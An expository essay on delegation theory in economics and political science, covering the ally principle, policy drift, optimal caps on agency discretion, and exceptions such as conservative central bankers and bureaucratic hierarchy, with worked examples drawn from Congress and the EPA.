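# The Ally Principle and Trading Discretion for Expertise

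## A principal, a better-informed agent and policy drift

Delegation occurs when someone with the authority to make a decision hands it to someone else, usually someone who knows more about the matter. Legislatures delegate to regulatory agencies, chief executives to middle managers, and politicians to policy advisers. The person who delegates gains the use of the delegate's knowledge but loses some control over how he uses it, and he may want something different from what she wants. Economists and political scientists have developed theories about when to delegate, whom to choose and how much freedom to give him. The best-known claim, the ally principle, is that she should choose the delegate whose preferences are closest to her own, and give a delegate more freedom the closer his preferences are to hers. A second line of theory, which the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty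 lead, begins with delegates who have no special knowledge when they take the job and need a reason to acquire it.

How strictly the United States should limit air pollution depends on the damage pollutants do, how emissions affect air quality, and what it costs to cut them. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast (1989), in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy*, described the knowledge on these points as voluminous and quickly changing. They argue that a legislature that can say exactly what it wants does best to write it into the statute. A legislature cannot do this when the right policy depends on arcane or shifting knowledge. So the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 gave the job of setting policy to the newly created Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), with few procedural requirements and considerable discretion. The view that expertise justifies agencies was already old by then. Tai (2013),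 in *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, traces it to Max Weber and to James Landis, who wrote in 1938.

But setting a pollution limit always involves trading some economic growth for cleaner air, and the officials who know the chemistry may make that trade-off differently from the legislators who gave them the job.

### The spatial model

Theorists put this situation into a small "spatial" model, so called because policies and outcomes are points on a line. The principal is the one who holds the authority, here Congress. The agent is the one to whom she may hand the decision, here the EPA. (Economists commonly write "she" for the principal and "he" for the agent, and the habit is handy even when both are institutions.) Somebody has to choose a policy x, the strictness of the limit. What people care about is the outcome y, how clean the air ends up. Between the two stands the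 state, ω, a fact about the world that the agent knows and the principal does not: how much cleaner or dirtier the air turns out than one would expect from a limit of that strictness. The outcome is

y = x + ω

with ω averaging zero.

Each side has an ideal point, the outcome it likes best. The principal's is 0, a label for the level of cleanliness beyond which Congress thinks further gains aren't worth the cost. The agent's is b, which measures the agent's bias. An EPA with b above zero wants cleaner air than Congress does. An agency that favors industry would have an ideal point below zero, and the same argument would apply with the signs reversed, since only the distance matters. The principal sets the agent's discretion, D, and the agent may pick any x from −D to D. The agent has no choice at D = 0 and full discretion if D is large enough never to constrain it.

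The principal loses y² and the agent loses (y − b)², so each side's loss grows more than proportionally with distance from its ideal point. These losses are enough to compare the two extreme arrangements.

Suppose the principal decides alone. She must fix x before she knows ω, so her expected loss is the average of (x + ω)², which equals x² plus the variance of ω. She cannot do anything about the variance, so she sets x = 0 and bears it:

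loss from deciding alone = σ², where σ is the standard deviation of ω.

Now suppose she gives the agent full discretion. He sees ω and picks x = b − ω, which cancels the state exactly and lands the outcome on his own ideal point every time:

loss from full delegation = b².

The principal should delegate when b² is smaller than σ², that is, when the agent's bias is smaller than the standard deviation of what she does not know.

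If ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, its variance is 1/12, or about 0.083, and its standard deviation is about 0.29. Delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.2 gives the principal a loss of 0.04, less than half her expected loss from guessing without his information. With a bias of 0.4, the loss from delegating is 0.16, and she does better to guess. Even at b = 0.2, delegating is better only on average. In two cases out of five, ω lies within 0.2 of zero, and her uninformed guess would have come closer to what she wanted than the agent's decision does. She accepts this to avoid the larger errors she would make when ω is far from zero.

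Squaring the losses is convenient but makes little difference to the argument. For any loss that grows with distance, the principal delegates if she prefers the outcome the agent will bring about to the best gamble she can take by herself (Jo 2010, *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*). If losses grow in proportion to distance, for instance, the average loss from guessing in the example above is 0.25 and the loss from delegating is b, so the threshold moves from 0.29 to 0.25. The assumption that ω is simply added to the policy, as in y = x + ω, matters more. It means that the uncertainty is the same size whatever policy anyone picks, and that someone who knows ω can hit any target he likes. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that surprisingly few results in this literature depend on risk aversion and surprisingly many on this fixed uncertainty.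 If strict limits had less predictable effects than lax ones, for example, a principal could reduce her uncertainty by choosing a lax one, which would change how she compares with an expert.

This form of the trade-off comes from the economist Bengt Holmström, whose work on it includes the discussion paper *On The Theory of Delegation*. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, credit him with introducing the problem in 1977, while Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, date the start of the literature to a 1984 publication. Holmström asked which decisions the principal should permit, not just whether she should delegate. Giving the agent limited discretion serves her better than giving full discretion or none.

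### Policy drift

In the model, the outcome under full delegation is b instead of 0 in every state. This shift away from what the principal wants and towards what the agent wants is called policy drift. *Delegation* (2013), a chapter of *Formal Models of Domestic Politics*, uses the term "bureaucratic drift" when the agent is an agency. Drift differs from slack, which is an official doing less work than he should, because an agent who drifts may be working very hard.

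A legislature often cannot correct a drifting agency by passing a new law, as McCubbins and colleagues explained. Their principal is a coalition of the House, the Senate and the President, each with its own ideal point and each able to block a bill. The three ideal points form a triangle, and the original law is a compromise somewhere inside it. If the agency implements a different point inside the triangle, at least one of the three prefers it to the old compromise and will block any attempt to go back. If the agency strays outside the triangle, all three want to change the policy, but they now bargain from a new starting position and are unlikely to agree on the same bill as before. The same vetoes can block attempts to punish the agency. McCubbins and colleagues therefore conclude that politicians have to constrain an agency before it acts, largely through the procedures it must follow.

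McCubbins and colleagues' history of air pollution law supports their claim that drift is hard to undo. After 1970 the courts read the law as requiring regulators to prevent significant deterioration of air quality, and the EPA issued rules to match. They argue that the enacting coalition had not anticipated this and could not recover its original bargain. Congress did reform the procedure in 1977, requiring the EPA to keep a fuller written record and explain the basis for its decisions more clearly. The episode is weaker evidence about agencies, because judges started the drift and the EPA followed. The spatial model does not include courts, and b represents the preferences of only one agent.

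### Expertise the agent has and expertise he must acquire

So far the agent has known ω from the start. In both Holmström's problem and the comparison of b² with σ², the agent's expertise is given, and the principal only has to make use of it while limiting policy drift. This assumption fits an agency that already employs the country's leading atmospheric chemists better than it fits a new agency, or an official who can choose whether to spend three years mastering a subject. Ball and Gao mention managers who gather information about how employees perform and advisers who conduct policy research. These people start out roughly as ignorant as the principal and must spend time or effort to learn the state.

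The arithmetic changes once learning is uncertain. Ball and Gao treat the agent's effort as the probability, e, that he finds out the state; if he fails, he knows no more than the principal does. Put that into the model here, with full discretion. An agent who has failed to learn ω aims at his own ideal point blind, setting x = b, and the outcome is b + ω. The principal then has his bias and her old uncertainty at once, for a loss of b² + σ², which is worse than deciding alone whenever he has any bias. Averaged over success and failure, full delegation costs her

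b² + (1 − e)σ²

and beats deciding alone only if b² is less than eσ². With ω uniform as before and an agent who learns half the time, the largest bias she can tolerate falls from 0.29 to 0.20.

This can change which agent the principal should choose. Suppose one official has a bias of 0.1 and learns the state ω one time in four, which gives the principal an expected loss of about 0.073. Another has a bias of 0.2 and learns it nine times in ten, which gives her an expected loss of about 0.048. She should choose the second, though his views are twice as far from hers. If both officials always knew ω, the losses would be 0.01 and 0.04, and she should choose the first.

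The arithmetic doesn't settle whether real officials with stronger or more distant views learn more. But e is clearly not a fixed trait of the agent. As Ball and Gao point out, an agent with little control over x has little to gain from better information about ω. When expertise has to be acquired, discretion therefore both lets the agent use what he knows and gives him a reason to learn it. Aghion and Tirole had made a related point about firms in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, which separates formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over what happens). Giving a subordinate more real authority promotes his initiative but reduces the boss's control. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty 2004) applies the same idea to government, where officials may invest in expertise specific to their present job.

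### What the simple model leaves out

The comparison of b with σ depends on several assumptions that are false of most governments and firms, some more damagingly than others.

The model has one principal with one ideal point. Congress has many members with different ideal points, which is why the vetoes described above exist. The model also has one agent, although an agency has many members. Jo objects that legislatures delegate to institutions of hundreds or thousands of people whose heads only partly control them, and that such a body may have no single ideal point for b to measure.

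The principal knows b. If she were unsure of it, her expected loss from delegating would be the average of b², so uncertainty would count against the agent even when his average bias was below the threshold of 0.29. Suppose he is equally likely to share her views exactly or to have a bias of 0.5. His average bias is 0.25, but her expected loss is 0.125 if she delegates and 0.083 if she decides alone.

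The model rules out payments between the principal and the agent. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) makes this assumption explicit. Its principal cannot commit to payments that depend on what happens, so she can only choose the set of decisions from which the agent picks. The assumption matters because an informed agent would always end up deciding if the two could pay each other freely and valued money alike. An agent with a bias of 0.4, for example, gains about 0.24 from getting the decision, because he escapes both the principal's ignorance and her different tastes, while she loses only about 0.08 by giving it to him. He could therefore buy the decision from her and leave both better off, and the same holds for every value of b. Legislatures do not sell regulatory authority to the officials who want it most, and they rarely pay regulators by results, so discretion is the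 main thing they can adjust.

Finally, the model assumes that both sides respect the limit on discretion. The agent stays between −D and D, which presumes that someone would notice a violation and could act on it. The principal does not overrule him inside that range, though she will be tempted to. Because she knows b, she can infer the state, ω, from his choice. If an agent with a bias of 0.2 sets x at 0.5, ω must be −0.3, and she would now like to replace his 0.5 with 0.3 to get her preferred outcome. An agent who expected this would stop choosing x = b − ω, and she could no longer infer ω from his choice. The principal can therefore keep her loss to b² only if she can commit herself, which in this literature means binding herself now to an action she would later prefer not to take.

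## What the ally principle says and why it holds

Suppose the principal can commit to the limits she announces. The name "ally principle" then covers two claims, that she should appoint the closest agent and that she should give a closer agent more discretion. Proving one does not prove the other, and Anesi and Seidmann treat them separately. In their version of the model, where ω takes finitely many values, the claim about appointments always holds, but the claim about discretion fails for small changes in bias.

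In 1988 Congress wanted to close some military bases and had to decide who would choose them and how much discretion they would have. According to *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999), the Defense Department had the expertise, but the Democratic majority remembered that closings after the Vietnam War had fallen largely on Democrats. Congress therefore gave the job to an independent commission and required that at least half of its staff be people who had never worked for the department. The commission had broad powers, subject to conditions such as a requirement that each closing pay for itself within six years, and Congress could only accept or reject the whole list. Two years later the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, proposed closings of his own, and more than 99 percent of the lost jobs would have been in Democratic districts. In the model's terms, Congress chose an agent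 with a smaller bias over an expert agent with a large one, and gave the chosen agent considerable discretion.

### Appointing the closest agent

An agent who has full discretion and knows ω brings about his own ideal point in every state. If one candidate has a bias of 0.1 and another a bias of 0.2, the principal gets an outcome of 0.1 from the first and 0.2 from the second, whatever ω is. She prefers the outcome nearer to 0, so she appoints the first candidate.

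The claim also holds if she limits what the agent may do. Suppose she forbids any policy stricter than some cap C. An agent with bias b wants x = b − ω. If that exceeds C, he sets x = C and the outcome is C + ω. The outcome is therefore the smaller of b and C + ω.

Suppose the principal replaces this agent with a closer one and leaves the cap at C = 0.3, with the same two candidates as before. If ω is −0.25, the cap stops both agents and the outcome is 0.05 either way. If ω is −0.15, the cap stops only the more distant agent, who produces 0.15, while the closer one produces 0.1. If ω is 0, the cap stops neither, and the more distant agent produces 0.2 while the closer one produces 0.1. The principal does no worse with the closer agent in any state, and she does better in some. She can then adjust the cap to suit him, which can only help her further. Anesi and Seidmann prove their result in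 the same way, by offering the closer agent the set of decisions designed for the more distant one.

This proof assumes that the two candidates lean in the same direction and know ω equally well, but it doesn't require squared losses or any particular view about which values of ω are likely.

### The best limit on discretion

Proving the claim about discretion requires finding the best limit for each agent and seeing how it changes with his bias. Let ω again be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1/2 and 1/2, and let the cap be D. The outcome is the smaller of b and D + ω. When the cap binds, the outcome ranges from D − 1/2, when ω is at its lowest, up to b.

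Raising the cap slightly shifts all these outcomes up by the same small amount. Because every value of ω is equally likely, the effect is to remove a thin slice of outcomes at the bottom end, near D − 1/2, and add an equally thin slice at the top end, at b. The principal gains from this as long as the bottom end is further from 0 than b is. She should stop when the two are equally far away, which happens when D − 1/2 = −b, so that

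D = 1/2 − b.

The second claim is that the best limit falls one for one as the agent's bias rises. An agent who shares the principal's views exactly may choose any policy up to 1/2, which covers everything he would want. An agent with a bias of 1/2 or more gets no discretion.

Her loss follows from the same picture. The cap binds when ω is below 2b − 1/2, which has probability 2b. In those states the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between −b and b, and the average of its square is b²/3. In the remaining states the outcome is b and the loss is b². Together these give

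loss with the best limit = (1 − 2b)b² + 2b(b²/3) = b² − (4/3)b³.

The table compares this with full discretion and with deciding alone.

| Bias b | Limit D | Chance that the cap binds | Loss with the limit | Loss with full discretion | Loss from deciding alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.0087 | 0.0100 | 0.0833 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.0417 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | 0.0747 | 0.1600 | 0.0833 |

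The limit hardly matters for a close ally. At b = 0.1 it reduces the principal's loss by 0.0013, while using his information at all reduces it by more than 0.07. The limit matters much more for an agent with a bias of 0.4. Her loss under full discretion would be almost twice her loss from guessing, but with a tight limit, using him is still slightly better than guessing. With the best limit she can gain from any agent whose bias is below 0.5, compared with 0.29 under full discretion. Her loss also rises steadily with b up to 0.5, so the closest agent remains the best appointment when she tailors the limit to each candidate.

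The range from −D to D has a floor as well as a cap, but only the cap ever stops the agent. An EPA that wants cleaner air than Congress does never chooses a limit that Congress, if it knew the facts, would find too lax. When the agency wants a lenient rule, Congress would want an even more lenient one, so a floor that forced the agency to be stricter would hurt them both. With D = 1/2 − b, the floor is b − 1/2, the laxest policy this agent would ever choose, so it has no effect.

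The cap sometimes prevents a policy that the principal, Congress, would have wanted. Take b = 0.25, so that the cap is also 0.25 and binds whenever ω is negative. If ω is between −0.25 and 0, the cap pulls the outcome towards 0, as Congress intended. If ω is below −0.25, the air is so much dirtier than expected that Congress would want a stricter rule than the statute permits. These cases alone don't show that the statute is too tight, because even in the worst of them the outcome misses Congress's ideal point by 0.25, no more than it would have missed in the other direction with full discretion.

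A cap can include an exception for emergencies. *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) mentions a German constitutional rule of 2009 that caps the federal structural deficit at 0.35 percent of GDP but permits larger deficits in emergencies. Such an exception helps only if somebody other than the agent can tell whether there is an emergency. In the spatial model only the agent observes ω, and an agent who could declare an emergency himself would do so whenever the cap stopped him.

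Laussel and Long also study a case where a floor is useful. The principal is a median voter who writes a constitution for future politicians, who will know the state but whose biases she doesn't know. She expects the biases to average zero and is less uncertain about them than about the state. She should impose both a cap and a floor, since the next politician might lean either way. The permitted range narrows as she becomes less sure of the biases, so the ally principle also applies to agents whose preferences are only possibly far from the principal's.

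### The uncertainty principle

A principal who knows less about the state should give more discretion. This is the uncertainty principle, and it follows from the same reasoning about the cap. If ω is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a, the lowest outcome under a cap is D − a instead of D − 1/2. Setting this equal to −b gives

D = a − b,

and the loss with the best limit becomes b² − (2/3)b³/a. Deciding alone costs a²/3.

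Suppose the agent's bias is 0.25 and the principal's uncertainty doubles, from a = 0.5 to a = 1. The best limit rises from 0.25 to 0.75. Her loss from delegating also rises, from 0.042 to 0.052, so the extra uncertainty makes her worse off. But her loss from deciding alone rises much more, from 0.083 to 0.333, so her gain from having the agent becomes nearly seven times as large.

Anesi and Seidmann also separate two versions of this principle. In the first, a riskier state leads the principal to give more discretion. In the second, it raises the value of delegation, which is how much better off she is delegating than deciding alone. Both versions hold when ω is uniform and its range widens evenly on both sides, but neither holds for every kind of added risk. Anesi and Seidmann report that Holmström proved the first version for squared losses and showed that it can fail for other loss functions.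 In their own example, which has three states that are not equally likely, added risk makes delegation less valuable.

One version can hold without the other, as the cap shows. With squared losses, the best cap makes the outcome average 0 across the states where it binds, which are those with low ω. If Congress becomes less certain about how favorable the good states might be, while its beliefs about the bad ones stay the same, it expects larger losses from guessing, so the agent is worth more to it. But the best cap stays the same because it doesn't bind in the good states.

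### The models of Holmström and of Epstein and O'Halloran

Holmström proved under fairly general conditions that a best set of permitted decisions exists. His leading case has a uniform state, squared losses and a bias that is the same in every state, and both versions of the ally principle hold in it. According to Anesi and Seidmann, Melumad and Shibano later showed that in this case the principal can't do better than the interval of decisions allowed by a simple cap, either by offering a menu with gaps or by promising to respond to the agent's reports in some elaborate way.

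The uniform distribution and the principal's ability to commit are strong assumptions. Alonso and Matouschek (2004) relax both in *Relational Delegation*. They allow a general distribution of the state, and their principal deals with a long series of agents, each for one period. She cannot commit, but if she overrules one agent, she may lose the cooperation of later ones. The paper finds that when the bias is small, it is still best to let the agent decide up to a threshold.

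Epstein and O'Halloran brought limits on discretion into the study of Congress. They make the argument in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999) and in their book, which contains the formal model and its proofs. McCubbins and colleagues had equated an agency's discretion with whatever the House, the Senate and the President could not agree to overturn. Epstein and O'Halloran point out that Congress can set tighter limits in the statute itself. For example, it might require farm price supports to stay between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price. If an agency broke such a limit, the courts would overturn its decision without any political coalition having to form. The spatial model's assumption that the agent stays between −D and D therefore has some basis in how American government works.

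In the simple model, a principal who doesn't delegate has to guess, but in Epstein and O'Halloran's account she turns to a legislative committee, which has some expertise and its own preferences. They compare the choice to a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it. They predict that Congress gives the executive more discretion when the executive's preferences are closer to those of the median member on the floor, when the relevant committee's preferences are further from the median member's, and when the policy area is more complex. The first two predictions are both forms of the ally principle, because Congress is choosing between the agency and the committee, and the third is the uncertainty principle.

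To test these predictions on 257 postwar laws, Epstein and O'Halloran assume that presidents control agencies through appointments and that party membership is a fair guide to preferences. An agency's bias is then small when one party holds both Congress and the presidency and large when government is divided. These assumptions largely ignore agencies with settled views of their own, such as one whose career scientists want cleaner air under every president.

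Two of their examples fit the spatial model to different degrees. Congress and the executive want much the same thing from airline safety, fewer accidents at a tolerable cost (a small b), and the subject is technical (a large σ), so Congress delegates. Tax law is technical too, but Congress writes it in great detail. Their explanation is that tax breaks are valuable favors that legislators want to hand out themselves. This is a reason to keep control even if the tax authorities shared Congress's views exactly, and comparing b with σ leaves it out.

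### Whether the principal has to dislike risk

Squared losses make the principal risk-averse, so she prefers a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average. The proofs here suggest why Bendor and Meirowitz nevertheless found that the theory as a whole is not a theory of insurance, in which she accepts a certain loss of b² to avoid a gamble with an average loss of σ².

The principal's attitude to risk does not affect the claim about appointments, because she never has to weigh one gamble against another. She compares a certain outcome of 0.1 with a certain outcome of 0.2, or compares two agents state by state under the same cap. The best cap sets the two ends of a range of outcomes, D − 1/2 and b, equally far from 0. This works for any loss that depends only on distance from 0 and grows with it, so with a uniform state every principal with such a loss sets the same cap, D = 1/2 − b.

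Even a principal who likes gambles delegates. Suppose her loss is the square root of the distance between the outcome and what she wants, so that she would rather have an even chance of missing by 0 or by 0.5 than miss by 0.25 for certain. Her average loss is 0.47 if she guesses and the square root of the agent's bias, b, if she delegates fully. She therefore prefers full delegation to guessing when b is below 0.22, compared with 0.29 under squared losses. Her attitude to risk changes how large a bias she will tolerate, but in each case she delegates because the agent's information brings the outcome closer to what she wants than a guess usually would.

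Attitudes to risk do matter in some extensions. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, considers a principal who doesn't know the agent's preferences and might try to sort agents by offering them different terms. If she is averse enough to large losses, she sets the same cap for all of them.

Every proof so far assumes that ω is simply added to the policy. Two informed agents therefore differ only in the outcome they aim for, and the principal needs to know only b about each of them.

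### Choosing between projects

Many decisions are choices between separate options rather than points on a line. A firm that has to hire one of two programmers cannot hire someone halfway between them, and its hiring committee may have different priorities, such as social skills rather than coding, without being biased in any fixed direction. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) studies this kind of choice. Each project brings the principal a profit and the agent a payoff, and only the agent knows both values. The correlation between profit and payoff, ρ, measures how closely the two sides' interests agree, so it takes the place of b.

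The agent can undersell a project to the principal but cannot oversell it. A hiring committee, for instance, can hide a candidate's certificates but cannot forge them. If the agent could say anything and his payoffs were unrelated to the principal's profits, she could do no better than pick a project at random.

With two projects, the principal maximizes her expected profit by setting a cutoff, c. She names one project as the default, which the agent may always choose, and lets him choose the other only if he can show that its profit is at least c. The best cutoff is the profit she would expect from the default, given that the agent would pass it over for a project worth c to her. If the two sides' payoffs are unrelated, the agent's preference doesn't predict profit, so the cutoff is the average profit of a project. If their payoffs are positively correlated, a default that the agent passes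 over is probably a poor one for her too, so she accepts a lower profit from the alternative.

For normally distributed payoffs, Goel and Hann-Caruthers prove that the cutoff falls as the correlation rises. Measured in standard deviations from the average profit, their condition

cΦ(tc) + tφ(tc) = 0, with t = ρ/√(2 − ρ²),

where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density, gives a cutoff of 0 when ρ is 0, about −0.33 when ρ is 0.5, and about −1.3 when ρ is 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, the cutoff falls without limit and the agent may choose whichever project he likes. With a negative correlation the cutoff rises above the average by the same amounts, until he can choose almost nothing but the default.

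The claim about discretion holds here without a spatial line or a fixed direction of bias, which suggests that it does not depend on the geometry of the spatial model. The proof covers only two projects and normally distributed payoffs. Goel and Hann-Caruthers conjecture, but have not proved, that a cutoff is also the best rule for more than two projects.

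## Exceptions to the ally principle when expertise is fixed

The proofs of the ally principle assume a single agent who stays within the limits set for him and answers to one principal. They also assume that the choice of agent affects only the policy he picks. Where these assumptions fail, a principal may prefer someone other than her closest ally, or may give an ally less freedom than a more distant agent. None of the exceptions below depends on bias making an agent learn more.

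### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does

Workers and firms set wages based on the inflation they expect, which depends on who runs the central bank. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain from a central banker who puts "too large" a weight on stable inflation relative to stable employment.

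Once workers and firms have agreed on wages, unexpected inflation makes labor cheaper and firms hire more. A government that thinks employment is normally too low is tempted to create that inflation, and a central banker who shares its views will do so. But workers and firms see this coming and agree on higher wages in advance, so society gets the inflation without the extra employment. Promising low inflation doesn't help, because everyone knows the government will want to break the promise once wages are fixed. A banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does is less tempted to create it, so people expect less inflation from him. But he also does less to protect employment when the economy suffers a shock.

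A textbook version of the model shows the size of the two effects. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expect when they set wages. Employment, measured from its normal level, is n = π − πᵉ + s, where s is a shock with a standard deviation of 2 points that only the banker sees in time to respond. The government's loss is π² + (n − 1)², so it wants no inflation and employment one point above normal. A banker who puts weight w on inflation minimizes wπ² + (n − 1)². People then expect inflation of 1/w, and a fraction w/(1 + w) of each shock passes through to employment.

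| Banker | Average inflation | Standard deviation of employment | Government's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the government's weight on inflation | 2.0 | 0.67 | 7.22 |
| The government's own weight | 1.0 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| Twice the government's weight | 0.5 | 1.33 | 3.47 |
| Cares only about inflation | 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| The government's own weight, with an inflation target of −1 | 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

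The best weight in this example is about 1.9, and a banker who cares only about inflation is worse than an ally. Rogoff proved that the best weight is large but finite.

The last row of the table shows a different solution, in which the government appoints a banker who shares its priorities but tells him to aim for inflation one point below what it wants. The lower target exactly offsets the temptation to inflate. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* shows that such a target does better than Rogoff's banker when employment shocks do not persist, and matches what the government would achieve if it could commit itself. Herrendorf and Lockwood reply in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* that people sometimes learn something about the coming shock before they sign wage contracts, so the temptation to inflate varies from one round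 of contracts to the next. If the government's targets and contracts cannot remove all of that variation, it still gains from appointing a conservative banker.

So the exception is fairly narrow. The government wants a banker who differs from it in one direction and by a limited amount, and if it can give him a suitable target, it may want him to share its priorities exactly. In either case it must leave him in charge after wages are fixed, when it would prefer someone laxer. According to Anesi and Seidmann, exceptions of this kind arise when the appointment is part of a larger game in which other people respond to the agent.

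### An agency with a head and a staff

A principal can often choose an agency's head but not its staff. Jo models such an agency as a boss and a subordinate who both know the state, ω. The subordinate picks a policy, and the boss either accepts it or spends time and effort replacing it. The boss therefore replaces the policy only if its outcome would be further than some distance c from his ideal point. If the subordinate's ideal point is within that distance, the subordinate picks the policy that achieves it. If it is further away, he picks the policy whose outcome is exactly c from the boss's ideal point, on the subordinate's side, and the boss accepts it.

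Suppose the staff of an environmental agency have an ideal point of 0.4 and c is 0.2. If the principal appoints a head who shares her views exactly, the outcome is 0.2. If she appoints a head at −0.2, who wants dirtier air than she does, the outcome is 0, which is what she wants. Jo uses the term "overshooting" for when the principal offsets the staff's bias with a head biased the other way.

The closer head can also make her less willing to delegate at all. If the standard deviation of ω is 0.1, she delegates only when the outcome would be within 0.1 of her ideal point. She would then delegate to the agency whose head is at −0.2 but not to the one whose head agrees with her. This is a problem for tests like Epstein and O'Halloran's, which infer an agency's bias from the president's party.

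The agency's choices can also be inconsistent. Suppose the head's ideal point is 0 and the staff's is 0.4. The head's loss is the distance between the outcome and his ideal point, plus 0.2 if he intervenes. If the only available outcomes are 0.4 and 0.25, the staff pick 0.4, and the head accepts it because changing it would bring the outcome only 0.15 closer to his ideal point. If the choice is between 0.25 and 0.1, the agency ends up with 0.25 for the same reason. But if the choice is between 0.4 and 0.1, intervening would bring the outcome 0.3 closer, so the agency ends up with 0.1. The agency therefore chooses 0.4 over 0.25 and 0.25 over 0.1, but 0.1 over 0.4, which no single person with fixed preferences would do.

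The principal may not want the head to have more control either. With the head at −0.2, cutting c from 0.2 to 0.1 would move the outcome from 0 to −0.1. Jo suggests this is one reason politicians leave ineffective bureaucratic structures alone.

The result depends on how the head controls the staff. Jo considers a head who notices the staff's choice only some of the time. If he rarely notices and he and the staff disagree enough, the staff choose their own favorite policy. The outcome is then the head's ideal point when he notices and the staff's when he doesn't, so the principal wants both of them close to her and the ally principle holds again. In another version, the head's cost rises with the size of the change he makes. The staff then start from an exaggerated policy, so that his partial correction produces exactly the policy they want. The principal should pick the agency whose staff's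 preferences are closest to hers, regardless of who the head is.

*The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy*, a journal article on the same problem, also concludes that hierarchy alone can undercut the ally principle. The principal still ranks agencies by their outcomes and prefers the one whose outcome is closest to 0, but she can't identify it from the head's views alone. If she could also choose staff who shared her views, she would have no reason to overshoot.

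### When only a few states are possible

With a continuous range of states and a simple cap, the agent gets exactly what he wants whenever the cap doesn't bind. If only a few states are possible, the principal can control him by leaving gaps between the policies she permits. In Anesi and Seidmann's example, jurors who want to reach a verdict may compromise by convicting on a lesser charge when the evidence on the serious one is unclear. The judge rules out this compromise by telling them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offense.

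Suppose three states are equally likely, and the principal wants a pollution limit of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the state. The agent always wants a limit stricter by b. If b is 0.3 and she permits exactly 0, 0.5 and 1, he will choose 0.5 when she wants 0, because 0.5 is closer than 0 to the 0.3 he wants. Anesi and Seidmann's solution is to permit 0.03, 0.57 and 1.03 instead. The middle option is now just strict enough that he is willing to choose 0.03 when she wants 0.

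If the agent's bias rises to 0.4, the best options become 0.10, 0.70 and 1.10. He still has three options, all stricter than before, and the variance of his choices rises slightly, from 0.167 to 0.169. By both measures, he has at least as much discretion as the less biased agent, so in this sense the claim about discretion fails for small changes in bias.

It still holds for larger changes in bias. Once the bias passes 0.5, the principal removes the strictest option, and at b = 0.6 she permits only 0.3 and 0.9. The claim about appointments holds throughout, except that she is indifferent between agents whose preferences are so close to hers that she gets exactly what she wants from any of them. In the example, her expected loss rises from 0.002 at a bias of 0.3 to 0.020 at 0.4 and 0.087 at 0.6. As the number of states grows, Anesi and Seidmann's results approach Holmström's.

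Their comparison of agents who know different amounts is more damaging. In one example, there are four equally likely states, in which the principal wants 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Two agents each have a bias of 0.4. The expert can tell all four states apart, but the amateur cannot tell the lowest two apart. The principal does best by letting the expert choose among 0.2, 0.6 and 0.87, which gives her an expected loss of 0.042. With the amateur, she does best by allowing 0.23 and 0.9, and her expected loss falls to 0.032.

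She gains because the amateur can't act on what he doesn't know. When she wants 0.33, an expert would want 0.73, so if she offered him the amateur's two options, he would choose 0.9. The amateur doesn't know whether she wants 0 or 0.33, so he chooses 0.23 in both states. She would even prefer an amateur with a bias of 0.45, who leaves her with a loss of 0.041, to the expert with a bias of 0.4. The agent can also benefit from his own ignorance. Anesi and Seidmann give the example of a defense attorney who would have to report a client's planned perjury to the court and so avoids asking overly detailed questions.

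This exception also occurs when there is a continuous range of states, as Anesi and Seidmann report that Ivanov found in Holmström's model. An agent who reliably knows roughly what the state is can be better for the principal than an expert with the same bias, but an agent who sometimes learns ω and otherwise knows nothing never is. Anesi and Seidmann conclude that evidence that political appointees know less than career officials does not show that politicians trade competence for loyalty. The ally principle still holds among agents who know the same things, but comparing biases can be misleading when agents know different things.

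### Limits that an agent can overstep

Statutes are often vague, and an agency can sometimes go beyond them without anyone noticing. For instance, it might weigh the criteria for awarding grants differently than Congress intended. Gailmard (2002), in *Principal Agent Models of Bureaucratic and Public Decision Making*, studies an agency that can overstep its limits but faces a penalty that grows with the size of the breach. The penalty might come from lawsuits by interest groups, which are harder to defend against when the agency has strayed further.

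The same idea fits easily into the spatial model. Let the agent lose k times the square of any excess over the cap D. When the cap binds, he goes a fraction 1/(1 + k) of the way from the cap to the policy he wants. If ω is uniform between −1/2 and 1/2, as before, the best cap and the principal's loss are

D = 1/2 − b(1 + 2/k)

loss = b² − (4/3)b³(1 + 1/k),

provided that some states remain in which the cap doesn't bind. When k is very large, these become the formulas for a cap that the agent always respects.

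The second formula implies that the principal's loss falls as the penalty for overstepping shrinks. With a bias of 0.25 and a cap that the agent respects, D is 0.25 and her loss is 0.042. With k = 2, she lowers the cap to 0 and her loss falls to 0.031. When a cap binds and the agent respects it, the policy doesn't respond to ω. If he can overstep it, he goes furthest beyond it when the air is dirtiest, which is also when Congress most wants a stricter rule. In milder states, the penalty still restrains his bias. The agency's own loss, including the penalty for its breaches, rises from 0.042 to 0.094.

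Gailmard reaches the same conclusion in his model. Legislators want it to be relatively easy for officials to overstep their limits, while officials want it to be difficult because they would then get more generous limits.

Both claims of the ally principle hold if the agents being compared face the same cost of overstepping. The best cap then falls faster as bias rises, by 1 + 2/k per unit of bias instead of 1. Gailmard's legislature can also pay to learn which half of the range ω lies in. It does this more readily when the agency's views are far from its own, and it then delegates less because it needs the agency less.

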